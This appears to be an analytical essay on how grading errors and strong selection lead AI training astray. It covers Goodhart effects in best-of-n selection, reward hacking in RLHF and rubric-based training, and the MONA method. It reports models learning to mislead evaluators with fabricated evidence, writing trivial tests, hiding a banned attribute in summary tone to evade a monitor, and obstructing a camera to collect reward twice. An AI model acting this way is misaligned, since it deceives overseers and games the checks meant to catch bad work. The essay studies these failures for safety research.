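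If merit accounts for a share h of the variance in outcomes, a single outcome correlates with merit at √h. A grade that correlates with outcomes at r correlates with merit at r/√h, so it is more informative about merit than a single outcome whenever r is greater than h.

| Share of outcome variance due to merit (h) | One result's correlation with merit | Grade's correlation with merit, r = 0.1 | Grade's correlation with merit, r = 0.3 |
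|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

With h at 0.2 and r at 0.3, the developer would have to carry out the same plan four times for the average result to be more informative than the grade. Adding a single result to the grade raises the correlation with merit only from 0.67 to 0.72. But when outcomes depend mostly on merit, as when a program passes or fails a thorough set of tests, a single result is much more informative than a weak grade. Nobody knows h exactly, so the rule is a rough guide.

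Training on thousands of plans changes the comparison between grades and results, because luck largely averages out but graders' consistent errors do not. If graders consistently overrate confident writing, collecting more grades will only teach the system more reliably to write confidently. A flawed outcome measure also produces consistent errors.

### How strong selection favours errors

If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, choosing from a larger pool always helps. In the example above, merit accounts for 45% of the winner's lead in score and error for the other 55%, whether the grader chose from ten plans or 10,000. With other kinds of error, a larger pool can do harm.

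Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented citation, that makes the grader score it five standard deviations above average regardless of merit. The grader's scores otherwise have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes, and the tricks barely lower it. With ten plans, the gain from choosing the top-scored one is still 0.46. With 100, there is about a 10% chance that at least one plan contains a trick, and the gain is 0.68 instead of 0.75. With 1,000, the chance is 63% and the gain falls to 0.36. With 10,000, the top-scored plan nearly always contains a trick and the gain is zero. If plans with tricks are worse than average, choosing the top-scored plan is then worse than choosing at random. A validity study of a few hundred plans would probably miss the problem.

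Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They treat a grade as the sum of true value and an independent error, and select only items graded above a threshold. If the error has much heavier tails than the value (extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit), the average value of the selected items returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error has light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the correlation between a measure and the goal fades very slowly when errors are normally distributed, but can turn negative when they follow a power law.

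Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, apply this reasoning to best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model (an automated grader) scores highest. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time, so a flaw confined to that 1% can spoil the choice while hardly affecting average accuracy. They distinguish four cases:

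| Error in the grade | Average quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (tails somewhat heavier than normal) | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for bad answers | Can fall below the average |

In simulations of the last case, quality eventually fell as n grew, even when the grader ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal, and shows that the relationship between the two matters, as well as the tails.

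Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the last case as a race between the highest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Suppose half of the answers are right, and right answers score one point higher on average. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and 1.5 among wrong ones. The two top scores are equal on average when

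E(k) = (difference in averages) / (difference in standard deviations) = 1/0.5 = 2

where k is the number of answers of each kind. This happens at about 27 of each, so with around 55 answers, choosing the top score is roughly as good as tossing a coin. With many more, a wrong answer usually wins. If the standard deviation among wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the crossover comes only after tens of thousands of answers. Yet the grader prefers the right answer in 71% of right–wrong pairs in the first case and 73% in the second, so a test of pairwise accuracy would hardly distinguish them. (Yano and colleagues give a simpler formula for the crossover, but it is too low for small pools, putting the first at about seven answers.)

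Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice, at least with moderate selection. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, though they think real errors are probably not independent of value. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 answers per question, and found only a few failures, all in code generation. They produced another failure by hiding the question from a reward model that was grading mathematics answers. Accuracy peaked when the model chose from four answers and was six percentage points lower when it chose from 256. With the question visible, accuracy didn't clearly decline for any of the reward models with up to 256 answers, but it could still decline with a larger pool, such as 10,000.

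### Training a system against its grader

Training on grades changes the system that writes the answers, whereas picking from a fixed pool does not. High-scoring kinds of answer become more common, so a trick that earns high grades can spread from one in 1,000 answers to most of them. Few of the expert studies tested judges whose grades shaped later work this strongly. Grant applicants do learn what panels like, but they submit a few proposals a year and hear back months later, while a model in training may receive thousands of grades a day.

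Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) could lead a language model to mislead people. RLHF usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains a language model to score well with it. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, but hardly more were correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. For reading questions, that share rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for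 its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The program also never gave the texts to the reward model. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

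They reran only one of the three experiments, did not repeat the human evaluations, and changed several things at once. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts to the text, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the limited information as realistic because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. That is a fair description of much grading, but the original paper had presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The result is best read as a warning about graders who cannot check the answer, as someone grading a ten-year plan often cannot.

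Newer studies mostly use AI graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to satisfy rubrics on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models check each rubric item that the training grader had newly credited. With a weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or when it implied a claim without stating it.

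Using a better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. All the judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show which answers would have helped a patient or a scientist more.

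Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an AI grader, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model being trained learned to exploit the bias. In the self-praise and word-choice runs, the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

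The model exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. The results of a validity study may therefore not hold after training. If careful authors tend to write clearly, a grader who likes clear writing will predict the outcomes of their work well. But training can teach a system to write clearly without being careful, and the same preference then causes errors.

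Other recent experiments show how large such effects can be. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained answers had earned credit by claiming to be correct. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the AI grader was told to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) is an extreme case, because it rewarded a model only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. On one set of tests with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. There is still little direct evidence on how reliable the grades of human experts with enough time would remain if models were trained to score well on them.

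### The case for judging actions in foresight

Even with these problems, training on results isn't a safe alternative, because systems can exploit outcome measures too. Ought argues that developers should train a system to take actions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine those actions thoroughly. It also suggests breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and check each one.

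One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had launched one before. But they trusted the parts largely because they had tested them. The example therefore supports judging a new plan in advance when its components have a record of results, and gives less support to judging a policy or research programme whose components lack one.

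Ought also acknowledges that a developer can almost always improve a system's score on any one metric by training the whole system on it. A reader of the forum version of the Ought essay doubted that companies would resist the pressure to do this. A funder whose reviewers' judgments correlate with results at 0.1 would feel the same pressure if a rival could train directly on a fast and apparently reliable measure of success.

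### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn the idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

It can therefore learn to set up a later reward in ways nobody intended. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

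reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards play no part in training the earlier step, so the system can learn to make long-term plans only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned a reward for correct tests, even ones too simple to be useful. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

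In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to approve it. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality determined the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

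In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one block. An agent trained to look far ahead obstructed the camera and collected the reward twice, whereas a MONA agent pushed in one block.

This simple environment also let Farquhar and colleagues vary the overseer's foresight. When they added random noise to the approval, the MONA agent solved the task less consistently. Letting the agent take a few later rewards into account restored its performance, and even with a lot of noise, it could succeed without cheating under some settings. But the researchers could recognise those settings because they already knew what the cheat was. Random noise is also a milder error than a consistent blind spot, which would push the system in the same wrong direction at every step.

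The quality of a MONA system's long-term plans therefore depends on how well the overseer's approval predicts their results. If the correlation is only 0.1, as it is for grant scores, training on approval can teach the system little about which plans work. Farquhar and colleagues accept some loss of performance. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake, and which an overseer would probably not have approved. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, but thought it might become necessary for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

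MONA also doesn't stop a system from exploiting the grader within a single step, for example by making a bad proposal sound convincing. The studies described above of training against graders all concern this kind of failure. A developer who uses MONA still needs graders who are hard to mislead.

More accurate predictions of the measured result are not always better. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to approve the model's steps. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so approve the cheat. In another test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. An overseer should therefore ask whether a step would lead to a result people want, rather than whether it will score well.

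### Easier judgments and delayed checks

The low correlations from expert studies mostly concern whole projects over several years. Checking whether a calculation is right or a dataset exists is much easier, and could have caught some of the flaws in the ideas that Si and colleagues tested. MONA also works best when steps are small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

Small errors in grading individual steps add up over a long plan. If 95% of the steps that a grader approves are sound, and errors are independent, a ten-step plan has a 60% chance of being sound throughout and a 50-step plan has an 8% chance. A grader who sees only one step may also lack the context to judge it. For example, another measurement could be essential or a waste of time, depending on earlier results. Even a plan whose steps are all sound can fail because its central idea doesn't work. Checking steps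 is therefore more useful for ruling out bad plans than for choosing among plans that all pass.

AI assistance can make checking easier and more thorough. In *OPD Before RL*, requiring quotations exposed much of the undeserved credit, and a human grader could ask an assistant to provide quotations too. The strong grader in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues kept false credits from growing but never eliminated them, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak grader, though less often. If the assistant and the system being graded had similar training, they may share blind spots, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors, as is also true with human judges.

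The developer can check for such errors by following some plans to their outcomes. It should compare top-scored plans from the trained system with plans drawn at random from the same pools. A correlation measured before training is not enough, because the plans change as the system learns what graders reward. A sample of typical plans could miss the worst errors, which may be among the highest scores.

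Testing whether top-scored plans do better than random ones can take fairly few outcomes. If grades correlate with outcomes at 0.3, the highest-scored of 100 plans should do 0.75 standard deviations better than a random one. Carrying out about 28 such top-scored plans and 28 random ones gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At a correlation of 0.1, the test takes about 250 of each. If the top-scored plans do no better in a test of adequate size, the developer should choose from smaller pools, stop training earlier or replace the grader. Gui and colleagues use half of their data to set a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check that the limit helps, so that they don't choose one that only looked good by luck.

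Using outcomes in this way brings back a little of the pressure that MONA is meant to remove. A developer who keeps retraining until a system passes the check selects for systems that do well on the outcome measure, including any that exploit it. This pressure is much weaker than it would be if the developer trained on every result, and using fresh outcomes for each check helps limit it. Delay is a harder problem, because if results take five years, the check measures how well graders judged plans from a system that the developer has probably long since replaced.
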